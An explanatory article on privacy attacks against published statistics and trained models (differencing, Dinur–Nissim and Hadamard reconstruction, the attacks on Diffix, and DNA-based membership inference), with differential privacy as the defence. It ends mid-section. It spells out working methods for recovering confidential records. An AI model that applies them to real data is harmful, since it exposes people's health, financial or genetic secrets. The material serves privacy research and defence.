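# Reconstruction and membership inference attacks, and differential privacy as a defence

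## Released data, attackers and what counts as a privacy breach

Statistical agencies, hospitals and technology companies hold confidential records about people and publish results computed from them: tables, averages, answers to researchers' questions and trained machine-learning models. These results do not list individual records, but many contain enough information for an outsider to work out some of the records. A reconstruction attack recovers the records of most people in a dataset, or one secret field from each. A membership inference attack determines whether a particular person's record was in the dataset. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is a condition on the procedure used to compute the results. It allows one person's data to change the probability of any output only slightly. Its defenders hold that a procedure meeting this condition limits all attacks of both kinds.

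### The curator, the mechanism and an invented survey

Most research on these attacks assumes that a trusted curator holds the original data, with one row per person, and that analysts, who need not be trusted, see only what the curator releases. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes a privacy attack as one that uses innocuous-looking released information to work out private details of individuals. The survey calls the procedure between the data and the analysts a mechanism, and its output a release.

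Suppose a town has 40,000 adults and its health department surveys 1,000 of them at random. Each row of the dataset holds one person's name, date of birth, sex, postcode, whether they smoke, and whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with cancer. The simplest query on such data is a counting query, which returns the number of people in the dataset with a given property. For example, 83 people in this dataset have had a cancer diagnosis. The results of several counting queries form a table of counts.

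| | Cancer diagnosis | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| Non-smokers | 59 | 741 | 800 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

A trained model fits the same description. If the department trains a model to predict cancer from age, sex and smoking, the training procedure is the mechanism and the fitted numbers inside the model are the release, computed from the 1,000 rows just as the 83 was. *Anonymization*, a review of the field by Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), groups trained models and artificial ("synthetic") datasets with summary statistics. It separates them from query systems, where the analyst chooses the questions and the system goes back to the rows for each answer. A model that people can use online is not a query system, because its answers come from numbers fixed during training. Query systems give an attacker far more options, because the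 attacker can choose what the curator computes.

The curator can also add noise, a random number, to the true count. With noise from a bell curve centred on zero and a standard deviation of 3, the 83 might become 81 or 87. For most purposes the 83 was already inexact, because readers usually want to know about the whole town, and another random 1,000 residents would have given another count. If 8% of the town's adults have had a diagnosis, the count in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6 people. This is the sampling error, and on a count it grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. Adding the noise raises the total error only to √(8.6² + 3²), or about 9.1. For this reason, Dwork and colleagues compare noise with sampling error and argue that noise of about the same size is tolerable. The comparison is less useful for a census, which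 tries to count everyone, and noise of 3 would badly distort a table cell whose true count is 4.

### Subtracting two harmless totals

Exact answers can expose a person even when each of them covers a crowd. Suppose an attacker knows that a man called Karl took part in the survey, knows his date of birth and postcode, and is confident that no other man in the survey shares both. The blunt approach is to ask how many men with that birth date and postcode have had cancer, to which the answer is 0 or 1. A curator can block this by refusing any question that picks out fewer than five people. The attacker then asks two others:

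- How many respondents have had a cancer diagnosis? (83)
- How many have had a cancer diagnosis and are *not* men with that birth date and postcode? (82)

Both satisfy the rule, and the difference between them reveals Karl's diagnosis. Gadotti and colleagues call this a differencing attack, though their example uses property ownership instead of cancer.

Private information can leak even when nobody asks a suspicious question. Lecture slides from Data Responsibly give the example of two professors at the same university. In March, the first publishes an article saying that there are 3,005 first-year students, 202 of them from families earning over $1 million a year. In April, the second publishes the figures as 3,004 and 201. Anyone who knows that John dropped out at the end of March can infer that his family earns over $1 million a year, although neither article alone disclosed anything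 about any student.

Gadotti and colleagues report that Matthews and co-workers examined 35 web-based systems through which US states share public-health data and found 9 of them vulnerable to differencing. A curator could in principle check each new question against all the earlier ones, but for some kinds of query that check is computationally intractable. Refusing to answer can also leak information, since the attacker may infer that the true answer would have revealed something. Adding noise protects better against a single subtraction. If each total has its own random error of about 3, the difference has an error of about 4, which hides a gap of one person. But an attacker who can get fresh noise on the same question many times can average it away.

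### What the attacker is after

Attackers can use differencing for different goals. The oldest is re-identification, which requires a release of individual records. Suppose the department publishes its 1,000 rows with the names deleted. The rows still include birth date, sex and postcode, which together single out most people, so an attacker can match them against a public list that includes names. Latanya Sweeney did this in 1997 with a medical insurance dataset and voter registration records, and identified the governor of Massachusetts's record. Agencies prefer to publish tables of counts largely because these contain no individual rows to match.

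Reconstruction recovers the individual rows from the released data. Suppose the attacker knows who took part in the survey, along with everyone's age, sex and postcode, and wants the column of cancer diagnoses. Dwork and colleagues call a mechanism "blatantly nonprivate" if some attack recovers at least nine-tenths of such a column from the release, though they add that any fraction close to one would do. Since 917 of the 1,000 respondents have had no diagnosis, an attacker could score 91.7% by writing "no" in every row. The definition rules this out by requiring the attack to work whatever the column contains, including 500 yeses scattered at random. An attack that meets this requirement must get its answers from the release, not from knowing how common cancer is.

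Recovering a column that isn't medical can also hurt people. *Research highlights*, Ted's blog post on attacks against published statistics, describes work by Steed, Qing and Wu on subsidised housing, in which public data can be used to identify households that have more occupants than the rules allow and so could face eviction.

Attacks on trained models often target a single record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who already has every training record but one and tries to reconstruct the last. OpenDP's catalogue of published attacks lists extraction as a separate goal for models that generate text or images. In extraction, the attacker tries to get the model to output a long, unique piece of its training data.

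In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a person's row tries to learn another field in it, as in the subtraction that exposed Karl. Some papers instead use the term for learning a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain disease. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls that property inference.

Membership inference has a narrower goal than any of these. The attacker may already hold Anna's complete row and only wants to know whether it was among the 1,000. This is also called "tracing" in the statistical literature. The answer hardly matters for a general health survey, since it reveals only that Anna filled in a questionnaire, but it matters a great deal for a clinic's patient list. Dwork and colleagues give the examples of an abortion clinic and a drug trial. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy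 Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) adds HIV patients and addiction treatment programmes. Every row in such data shares the same sensitive value, so anyone who learns that Anna is in the dataset also learns her diagnosis. Membership inference can also be a first step, because an attacker who knows that Anna took part has reason to go after the fields they do not know.

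Jebreel and colleagues doubt that this second step reveals much. They argue that membership is no secret if the data cover a whole population. If the data cover only part of it, the attacker cannot be sure that a match is Anna rather than somebody with the same known details, so she can plausibly deny it. This is a fair objection to the idea that membership reveals *other* facts about a person. It is much weaker for the clinic, where membership itself was the secret, and weaker still if the attacker holds something as distinctive as a DNA profile.

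### What an attacker could have inferred anyway

In the survey, 12% of smokers have had a cancer diagnosis, against about 7% of non-smokers. An insurer that reads the table and knows that Mr S smokes will raise its estimate of his risk, so it has learned something about his health from a release of confidential data. Traditional disclosure-avoidance methods would call this a breach, because they compared what an outsider believes about a person before and after the release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that this comparison makes learning any general fact a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

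Dwork and colleagues instead ask whether an outsider could have learned the same thing about Mr S from a release computed without his data. If he never took part, the answer is yes. If he did, deleting his row changes the share among smokers to 23 in 199 or 24 in 199 (11.6% or 12.1%), and the insurer comes to the same conclusion. What the insurer could infer about him without his row is the baseline, and only what an attacker learns beyond the baseline counts as a breach. Karl's case is a breach, because everything the subtraction revealed came from his own data. Without his row, both totals are 82 and the difference is zero whatever the state of his health, so the attacker learns nothing about it.

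One reason for drawing the line here is that statistical work exists to find facts about populations. Another is that a curator would have to release nothing to keep a promise that nobody will learn anything about a person from a release. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) discuss the case of Mr S in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a statement that Dwork, Smith, Steinke and Ullman also signed. They write that the inference about smokers predates his birth, and that to call it a violation of his privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack." Mr S may still pay more for his insurance, and whether a definition of privacy should cover that harm remains in dispute.

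The baseline also changes how an attack should be scored. Always guessing that a respondent does not have cancer is right 91.7% of the time, so an attack with a 94% success rate improves on the baseline by 2.3 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues call this difference the attacker's advantage. Their attacker already holds all the other rows, so the baseline can also include anything the attacker can learn about smokers from them. According to *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), researchers recognised only in 2014, in two independent works, that attribute inference needs a baseline.

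### Two kinds of error

Averages also hide a problem that is most visible in membership inference. An attack usually gives each person a score and flags everyone above some threshold as a member. Its true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Instead of these two rates, researchers long reported accuracy on a test set that is half members and half non-members, which equals the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate.

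Very different attacks can have the same accuracy. Suppose a clinic in the town has 1,000 adults on its patient list, leaving 39,000 who are not on it. The three attacks below are all 60% accurate.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Patients flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 600 | 15,600 |
| 100% | 80% | 1,000 | 31,200 |

The attack in the top row exposes 200 people with certainty. The attack in the middle row is nearly useless, because a person it flags has a 3.7% chance of being a patient, compared with 2.5% for a name picked at random.

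Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, kept another 25,000 aside, and ran a standard attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on a picture is low. The attack was 60% accurate overall. On the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On the 1% with the highest error, it was right every time, so it was good at identifying pictures that were not in the training data, which seldom harms anyone. Conversely, an attack can breach some users' privacy even when its average accuracy is close to chance. If it is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, its average accuracy is 50.05%, but it always reveals whether those few users were in the training data.

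Carlini and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The practice has caught on, and newer attack papers such as *LeakBoost* (2026) follow it. Jebreel and colleagues think that it still flatters the attacker, because members are usually rare. What an attacker needs to know is the chance that a flagged person really is a member, called the precision. If p is the share of members in the population,

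precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the clinic p is 2.5%. An attack that flags 10% of patients at a false positive rate of 0.1% picks out 100 patients and 39 other people, a precision of 72%. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% before they will call an attack reliable, and at the same true positive rate that would take a false positive rate of about 0.013%. Carlini and colleagues prefer the two rates to precision because p is often unknown. The 95% bar is also a demanding one if the question is harm. Someone whose apparent chance of being on an HIV clinic's list has just gone from 2.5% to 72% can still deny it, but an employer or a relative may not wait for the other 28%.

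## Reconstructing records from noisy counts

Noise with a standard deviation of 3 on each total hides Karl's diagnosis from an attacker who only subtracts one total from another. It protects much less against an attacker who collects answers to many different questions and solves for every respondent's diagnosis together. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, worked out how much noise a curator needs to stop such an attacker. Their paper introduced reconstruction attacks and led directly to the definition of differential privacy three years later.

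### One secret bit per person

In Dinur and Nissim's model, the attacker knows everything about the n people in a dataset except one yes-or-no fact about each. In the town survey, that fact would be the cancer diagnosis. The secret column has entries s₁ to sₙ, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The attacker asks counting queries such as "how many female smokers born before 1960 have had a diagnosis?" Each query selects a subset of the respondents by their known details, and the curator replies with the number of 1s in that subset, plus some error.

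A query can select any subset of respondents without naming them, provided that no two respondents share all their known details, because some property, however contrived, then picks out exactly that subset. Each reply is therefore an approximate equation, such as s₃ + s₁₇ + s₂₀ + s₄₁ ≈ 2, and the attacker must solve many such equations for n unknowns.

### Asking every possible question

An attacker with unlimited time could ask about all 2ⁿ subsets. Suppose every reply is off by at most αn, where α is a fraction such as 0.05. The attacker searches for a column of 0s and 1s that fits every reply to within αn. The true column fits, so at least one exists. The search may find a different one, but any column that fits is wrong about at most 4αn people.

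The proof needs only two of the 2ⁿ replies, as Nikolov and Bannatyne (2017) show in their lecture notes *Algorithms and Complexity in Private Data Analysis*. One of the subsets consists of exactly the people whose true value is 1. If there are t of them, the curator's reply is within αn of t. The number of 1s in the attacker's column for this subset is also within αn of the reply, so it is at least t − 2αn, and the column misses at most 2αn of the true 1s. The other subset consists of exactly the people whose true value is 0. The true count there is 0, so the reply is at most αn and the attacker's column contains at most 2αn false 1s. In total, the column is wrong for at most 4αn people. The attacker doesn't need to know which two subsets these are, because the attack asks about every subset.

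With 5% error, then, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets. In the survey, every count could be off by 50 people and the attacker would still get at least 800 of the 1,000 rows right. How much this improves on guessing depends on how evenly the answers are split. If the column recorded votes in a close referendum, guessing would get only about 500 right. For cancer, writing "no" in every row already gets 917 right, and the attack is guaranteed to beat that only if every count is off by at most 20 people.

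The result matters even though nobody will ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, because it also applies to a single published table. If an agency published a noisy table from which analysts could work out any count to within a percent or so, anyone with the table would hold the answers to all 2ⁿ questions without having asked one, so the table could not protect the people in it. Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, call this disappointing for the many research statisticians who had hoped for a one-off procedure that would make a database safe for questions nobody had yet thought of. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, quote the general principle from a textbook by Dwork and Roth, who named it the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably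 destroy privacy."

### About n questions, and errors below √n

Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs far fewer questions but more accurate replies. The attacker picks random subsets, flipping a coin to decide whether to include each person, and again looks for a column that fits all the replies.

Suppose a candidate column is wrong about m people. A random subset contains roughly half of them, and the candidate's count for the subset typically differs from the true count by around √m/2. If the largest error in any reply is E and the two counts differ by more than 2E, no reply can be within E of both, so the attacker can discard the candidate. Ullman and Smith base a proof on this idea in their lecture notes, *What is Aggregate?* (2021). Its key step, which they only sketch, is that a single random question has at least a one-in-ten chance of making the counts differ by more than √m/4. With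 20n questions, the chance that a given bad candidate is never discarded is at most (9/10)²⁰ⁿ, which is less than 2⁻²ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ candidates, so the chance that any bad one remains is below 2⁻ⁿ. With their constants, the attacker ends up wrong about at most 256E² people.

The √n threshold comes from the square in that bound. Doubling the error quadruples the number of people the attacker may get wrong, and once E is around √n, the bound covers the whole dataset and no longer guarantees that the attacker learns anything. If E is smaller than √n by a large enough factor, the attacker recovers nearly every secret. For 1,000 people, a bound of 256E² is useful only if the errors are smaller than 2, but Ullman and Smith didn't try to make the constants tight, and attacks do far better in experiments.

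Checking 2ⁿ candidates one by one would still take too long, so the attacker uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers when every constraint limits a weighted sum. The attacker provisionally lets each person's value be any number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for a diagnosis. Software can then find, in a reasonable time, values that fit the replies, and the attacker rounds each to 0 or 1.

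A curator has good reason to want errors below √n, because noise smaller than the sampling error has little effect on analysts' results. But if the curator adds that little noise and answers slightly more random questions than there are respondents, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire column.

### Four people by hand

Dwork and Yekhanin replaced the random subsets with n fixed ones, which makes both the attack and its proof much shorter. For example, four people, Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev, might have true values of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The attacker asks for four counts, and the curator adds a small error to each.

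| Subset | True count | Reply | Signed total from the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Ada and Cleo | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Ada and Ben | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Ada and Dev | 0 | 0.1 | −2.1 |

The signed total is the count inside the subset minus the count outside it. The attacker gets it by doubling the reply and subtracting the reply for everyone, so that for Ada and Cleo it is 2 × 0.8 − 2.3 = −0.7. To recover one person's value, the attacker adds the signed totals of the subsets that include the person, subtracts those of the subsets that don't, and divides by four:

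- Ada: (2.3 − 0.7 + 0.1 − 2.1) / 4 = −0.1
- Ben: (2.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 2.1) / 4 = 1.3
- Cleo: (2.3 − 0.7 − 0.1 + 2.1) / 4 = 0.9
- Dev: (2.3 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 2.1) / 4 = 0.2

Rounding gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is correct for all four, although every count covered at least two people and every reply was wrong.

The same recipe works for any n that is a power of two, and an attacker can pad a smaller dataset with imaginary people whose value is 0. The plus and minus signs form a Hadamard matrix H, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For four people it is

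+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

and putting four copies of a grid together, with the signs in the bottom right copy reversed, gives the grid for twice as many people. Multiplying H by itself gives n times the identity matrix, so applying H twice and dividing by n returns the original column.

The proof starts from the attacker's noisy totals, Hs + e, where Hs contains the true signed totals and no entry of e is larger than D. Multiplying by H and dividing by n gives s + He/n. Multiplying by H stretches any vector by a factor of exactly √n, so the sum of the squares of the entries of He/n is the sum for e divided by n, which is at most nD²/n = D². Rounding gets a person wrong only if the error in that person's value is at least ½, and such an error contributes at least ¼ to the sum. Rounding therefore gets at most 4D² people wrong. In the example, the squares add up to 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01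 + 0.04 = 0.15, which is less than ¼, so rounding gets everyone right.

An error of up to E in each count becomes an error of up to 3E in a signed total, so the attacker is wrong about at most 36E² people. If the town's health department answered these questions with errors of at most 1, the attacker would misjudge at most 36 of the 1,000 respondents, while guessing "no" for everyone would misjudge 83. Apart from the overall total, every question covers half the (padded) list, so a rule against questions about small groups would not block any of them. The computation takes on the order of n log n steps, compared with the worst case of about n⁵ log⁴ n that Dwork and Yekhanin give for the original linear program.

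Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed in 2007 that an attacker can still reconstruct a column when the curator answers most questions well and a few wildly wrongly. Their attack looks for the column that minimises the sum of the absolute errors, and it works efficiently when slightly under a quarter of the replies are wildly wrong. With unlimited computing time, an attacker can tolerate almost half. Dwork and Yekhanin explain why half is the limit. A curator could answer half the questions from the true column and half from a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped. The attacker could not then tell a column of all 0s from a column of all 1s, but the answers would be useless to honest analysts too.

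### Which published results supply the equations

*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) showed that ordinary publications can supply equations as good as those from contrived subsets, which few analysts ask about and few agencies would publish answers for. For example, a table that crosses sex and smoking with cancer gives the number of female smokers with a diagnosis, which is the sum of the secret bits over the female smokers. Every cell in such a table gives an equation of this kind.

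If the curator publishes a table for every combination of k known yes-or-no attributes with the secret one, the attack needs the number of combinations to be at least of the order of n. For 1,000 people, that takes about 46 known attributes crossed two at a time (1,035 pairs), or about 20 crossed three at a time (1,140 triples). These figures are rough because the theorem does not specify its constants. The proof also assumes that the attributes behave like independent coin flips. Age, sex and smoking do not, so real tables contain more repetition and the attack may need more of them. With these caveats, the noise threshold is again √n per cell.

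Regression coefficients also reveal weighted sums of the secret bits, although they look much less like counts. A logistic regression estimates each person's probability of a diagnosis from known attributes, and the software chooses the coefficients that best fit the data. At the best fit, for each attribute, the sum of its values over the people who have had a diagnosis exactly equals the sum over everybody of the attribute times the predicted probability. The attacker knows the attributes and can compute the predicted probabilities from the published coefficients, so they can calculate the second sum. This gives them the first, which is a sum of the secret bits weighted by the attribute values. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found the same structure in linear regression and in the published error rates of decision trees.

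But each coefficient yields only one equation, so a paper that reports ten coefficients for 1,000 patients gives an attacker ten equations in 1,000 unknowns. The theorem applies when a curator publishes a separate regression for each of at least 2n attributes, with noise well below 1/√n on every coefficient. Genetic studies run hundreds of thousands of regressions, one per marker, but an attacker would need the participants' genomes to exploit them this way.

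The attack fails on some releases, such as a histogram of diagnoses by ten-year age band, where each person is in exactly one cell. Moving a diagnosis from one 60-year-old to another changes none of the counts, so the attacker cannot tell which of the two has it. Finer cells help the attacker little if the counts are noisy. Even with one cell per person, an error of 1 on each count hides everybody, because a true 0 and a true 1 can produce the same reply. The same error on Dwork and Yekhanin's counts of half the list exposes at least 964 people in 1,000. Overlap between the groups makes a set of counts dangerous because it lets the attacker combine the replies, and a minimum group size does not prevent overlap.

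According to Dwork and colleagues, reconstruction works exactly when any two columns that differ for many people also differ on at least one published count by more than twice the error. Histograms fail this test. Threshold counts ("how many people under 40, under 41, under 42…") also fail it, at least at errors near √n. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, a curator can answer both kinds of query under differential privacy with errors far below √n.

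### The attack on Diffix

Diffix was a commercial query system from the start-up Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It let analysts ask unlimited questions about a confidential database. To resist known attacks, Diffix accepted only part of the query language SQL, withheld small counts and adjusted extreme values. It also added the same noise each time a question was repeated, so an attacker could not average the noise away. Every condition in a question added another layer of noise, with a standard deviation of 1. This last rule was an obstacle to Dinur and Nissim's attack, because specifying a random subset person by person takes a number of conditions proportional to n, and the layers add up to noise of order √n.

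Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, avoided this problem by using single conditions that each select a random-looking half of the people. One condition doubles each client's number, raises the result to the power 0.7 and selects the clients for whom the third decimal digit is below 5. It excludes client 2001, whose result is 332.3487, and includes client 2003, whose result is 332.5812. They produced 3,500 such questions by changing the multiplier, the power and the decimal place.

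From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to researchers who could break Diffix on test copies of real datasets. Cohen and Nissim chose a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They assumed that the attacker knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status. They worked on four blocks of 73 to 142 clients and asked 3,500 questions about each block. Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4, which is less than √n for these blocks (8.5 to 12). The linear program correctly recovered the status of all 455 loans.

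That perfect score comes from a later reanalysis of the replies. In the original tests, with a slightly different program, accuracy was 100% on two blocks, 95% on another and 75% on the last. Cohen and Nissim traced the 75% result to rounding. For large client numbers, the questions with the highest powers needed more decimal places than Diffix seemed to compute. When they dropped those questions, accuracy on the last block rose to 100%.

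In laptop simulations with 100 people and 2,550 questions, the attack's average accuracy stayed at 99% or better until the noise's standard deviation reached 5, and at 95% or better until it reached 7, which is not far short of √100. Each linear program took less than four seconds. Another simulation addressed the objection that an outsider would not have the client numbers. Cohen and Nissim used similar questions over a range of 100 possible numbers, identified 11 of the 12 that were in the table, and wrongly included none of the other 88.

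Aircloak confirmed the attack and changed Diffix to block mathematical functions on columns, such as client number, where most values belong to a single person. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), a companion post by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, describes a second contest the company ran two years later. Dick, Joseph and Schutzman attacked a table of taxi rides using the pick-up latitude. The column contained so many zeros that Diffix did not treat it as identifying, but its last few decimals were practically random. They recovered whether passengers had paid by cash or card with over 95% accuracy. By attacking one digit at a time, they also fully reconstructed about 90% of the social security numbers in a table. Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic inside rounding functions. The post points out that this stops one way of making random-looking subsets but leaves others open.

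The designers later greatly simplified the system. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that can do little more than count rows by group. They concede that it protects less than differential privacy with strict settings. They defend the trade-off on the grounds that Elm allows unlimited questions, gives more useful answers, and is weaker only against attackers with "very rare prior knowledge". They also observe that malicious re-identifications of properly anonymised data hardly ever come to light, but this is weak evidence because a successful attacker has little reason to announce the attack. The prior knowledge may not be so rare either, since the 2018 attacker needed only a list of client numbers, which many of a bank's own staff could have had. Still, both attacks on Diffix took place in contests with the vendor's cooperation, and they show what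 a skilled attacker can do, not how often such attacks happen. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a much larger reconstruction from its own published tables.

### Publishing half the records

Stopping reconstruction does not make a release private. Suppose the health department picks 500 of its 1,000 respondents at random and publishes their complete rows. Analysts can estimate any count for the full survey by doubling the count in the published half. For the 83 diagnoses, the doubled count has a standard deviation of about 9, close to the survey's existing sampling error.

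A reconstruction attacker now faces a hard limit, because the published rows contain no information about the other 500 people's answers. If the secret column is a series of coin flips, the attacker can copy the 500 published bits and guess the rest, getting about 750 right. No other method can improve on this, and it is well short of the nine-tenths that Dwork and colleagues require before they call a mechanism blatantly nonprivate. The same example shows that the √n threshold is close to the best any reconstruction attack can do. According to the calculation in *What is Aggregate?*, a random sample of a fixed share of the records answers 20n counting queries with errors of order √(n log n). An attack that tolerated errors much larger than √n would therefore succeed against the sample too, which is impossible.

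Yet the department has exposed everything it promised to protect about the 500 people in the published half. Anyone who knows Karl's birth date and postcode has an even chance of finding his diagnosis in the file. Dwork and colleagues report that they often hear people defend weak protections by saying that only a few people will be hurt. They answer that anyone who accepts such a risk can simply publish a small random sample, which is easy and gives accurate statistics. In the health department's case, those few people would include about 40 with a cancer diagnosis.

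## Membership inference from published averages

A release can reveal who took part in a study even if it contains no individual rows and no cross-tabulations. Geneticists looking for the causes of a disease often publish the share of patients who carry a particular variant at each of several hundred thousand points in the genome. Until 2008 they generally assumed that nobody could be identified from these averages. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that anyone who has a person's DNA can compare it with the averages and tell whether that person was in the study.

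### Mixed DNA and the genomic response

Homer and colleagues wanted to help forensic investigators determine whether a suspect had contributed to a mixture of DNA, such as the one left on a surface that many people have touched. They used SNPs, which are points in the genome where two versions, here A and B, are both common. A person inherits one copy from each parent, so A makes up 0%, 50% or 100% of that person's copies, but it can make up any share of the copies in a mixture.

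At each SNP, the test compares the person's distance from a reference population with their distance from the mixture. Suppose Anna has two copies of A, and A makes up 30% of copies in the reference population and 31% in the mixture. She is 70 points from the population and 69 from the mixture, so the difference is +1, which counts towards her being in the mixture. The test averages these differences over all SNPs and divides the average by its standard error. The result should be near zero for an outsider and well above zero for a contributor, whose DNA has pulled the mixture slightly towards them.

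Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from volunteers in HapMap, a public catalogue of human genetic variation, and measured it on commercial chips, one of which covered 504,605 SNPs. Some mixtures contained equal amounts from 41 or 47 volunteers. Others added 184 more people, and in the hardest of these the 47 volunteers supplied only 5% of the DNA, or about 0.11% each. In all the mixtures of more than 40 people, the test identified every volunteer who had contributed and flagged no other volunteers. On the largest chip, 50,000 SNPs distinguished contributors from non-contributors as well as the full set did. The test also worked on two-person mixtures in which one person supplied 10% or 1% of the DNA, but there it also flagged relatives of the contributors.

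Membership is easier to infer from a published table than from a tube of DNA, because the table contains no laboratory noise. Homer and colleagues warned that studies did not fully hide who had taken part by releasing only summary frequencies, a practice meant partly to mask individual data. Many studies publish separate frequencies for patients and a healthy comparison group, so an attacker can run the test on each and learn whether the person had the disease.

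The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in 2008 by moving summary results from open websites to controlled access, which researchers must apply for. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also changed its access policy, according to the survey by Dwork and colleagues. NIH has since reversed its decision for most studies, so anyone can now see their summary results in its repositories. The director of its genome institute (NHGRI) announced the change in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018). NHGRI's *GSR update FAQs* describe the resulting rule and date the notice that introduced it to May 2019. The institution that submits a study can still keep its summary results under controlled access, for example if the participants come from an isolated area or have a rare or stigmatised trait. A draft policy from NIH (2025), open for comment until March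 2026, would require controls on individual genomic data but lists summary results among the data that typically should not be controlled.

### How tiny shifts add up

In a study of 1,000 people, one participant barely affects any single average. Suppose the study reports on many independent yes-or-no attributes, each of which half the population has. Every published percentage should then be about 50, give or take a sampling error of 1.6 points. If Anna took part, the expected percentage is 50.05 for an attribute she has and 49.95 for one she lacks. A single percentage is almost no use to the attacker, because the sampling error is over thirty times as large as Anna's effect.

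The attacker therefore combines all the attributes into one score, adding the published percentage minus 50 for each attribute Anna has and subtracting that difference for each one she lacks. If she did not take part, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder that grows with the square root of the number of attributes. If she did take part, each term is 0.05 higher on average, so the total shift grows in direct proportion to the number of attributes.

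| Attributes | Expected score if Anna took part | Typical random variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 16 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 158 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10 |

With 100,000 attributes, a cut-off halfway between zero and the expected score would misclassify about one person in 3.5 million. With 25,000 attributes, the attacker could still identify 97% of participants at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the town's clinic published 25,000 independent averages for its 1,000 patients, a flagged person would have a 96% chance of being a patient, which is above Jebreel and colleagues' 95% threshold.

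The ratio in the table is √(d/n), where d is the number of attributes and n the number of participants. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, found the same dependence for genetic data, where the power of the test is roughly proportional to the number of independent SNPs divided by the sample size. In practice the attacker must also estimate the population averages, usually from a reference sample. Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues analysed this case in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (2009), partly to advise researchers on how many SNPs they could safely publish. If the study's averages are exact and the reference sample is about as large as the study, an attacker needs on the order of n log(1/δ) attributes to keep both error rates below δ.

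The town's health survey would be safe from this test if it published only ten averages, because the ratio for 1,000 respondents would be 0.1. The test is dangerous for data with thousands of attributes per person, such as genomes and purchase histories.

### Noisy averages and a single outsider

An agency might hope to defeat the test by rounding the averages or adding noise. Dwork, Smith and colleagues showed in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (2015) that a simple version of it still works, and that the attacker doesn't need to know how the curator distorted the figures. They write each attribute as +1 if a person has it and −1 if not, so an average of 0 means that half the participants have it. The attacker then takes these steps:

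1. Multiply each of Anna's values by the published average for that attribute, and add up the products.
2. Do the same for one random outsider from the same population.
3. Flag Anna as a participant if her total exceeds the outsider's by more than a threshold.

Each total measures how strongly a person's attributes correlate with the published averages. If Anna did not take part, she and the outsider are two random draws from the same population, and neither influenced the averages, so the difference between their totals is as likely to be negative as positive. For d independent attributes, the difference exceeds 2√(d ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. This limit on false accusations holds even if the published averages are very inaccurate.

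To detect a participant, the attacker needs the published averages to be at least roughly right. Suppose that every participant has a certain attribute, so that its exact average is +1, and that the curator's error is always less than ½. The published figure must then be above ½. If the n participants are changed one at a time until nobody has the attribute, the exact average falls to −1 and the published figure must end below −½. The published figure has fallen by more than 1 in n steps, so each change moved it by more than 1/n on average. The curator can let some people's data count for more than others', but cannot make the figures independent of everyone's data. Dwork and colleagues prove that, over d attributes, the average participant's total exceeds the outsider's by an amount on the order of d/n.

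For the attack to work, this lead must exceed the random variation. An attacker with only one outsider to compare against cannot subtract the population averages, which may be far from 0, so the variation is of the order of √d. The lead, d/n, exceeds this once d exceeds n². An attacker with a larger reference sample can estimate the population averages and subtract them. The remainder of each published figure is then about as small as the curator's error, α. This reduces the variation to about α√d, so the attack needs only about α²n² attributes.

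The table gives the resulting requirements without constants or, in the attribute counts, logarithmic factors.

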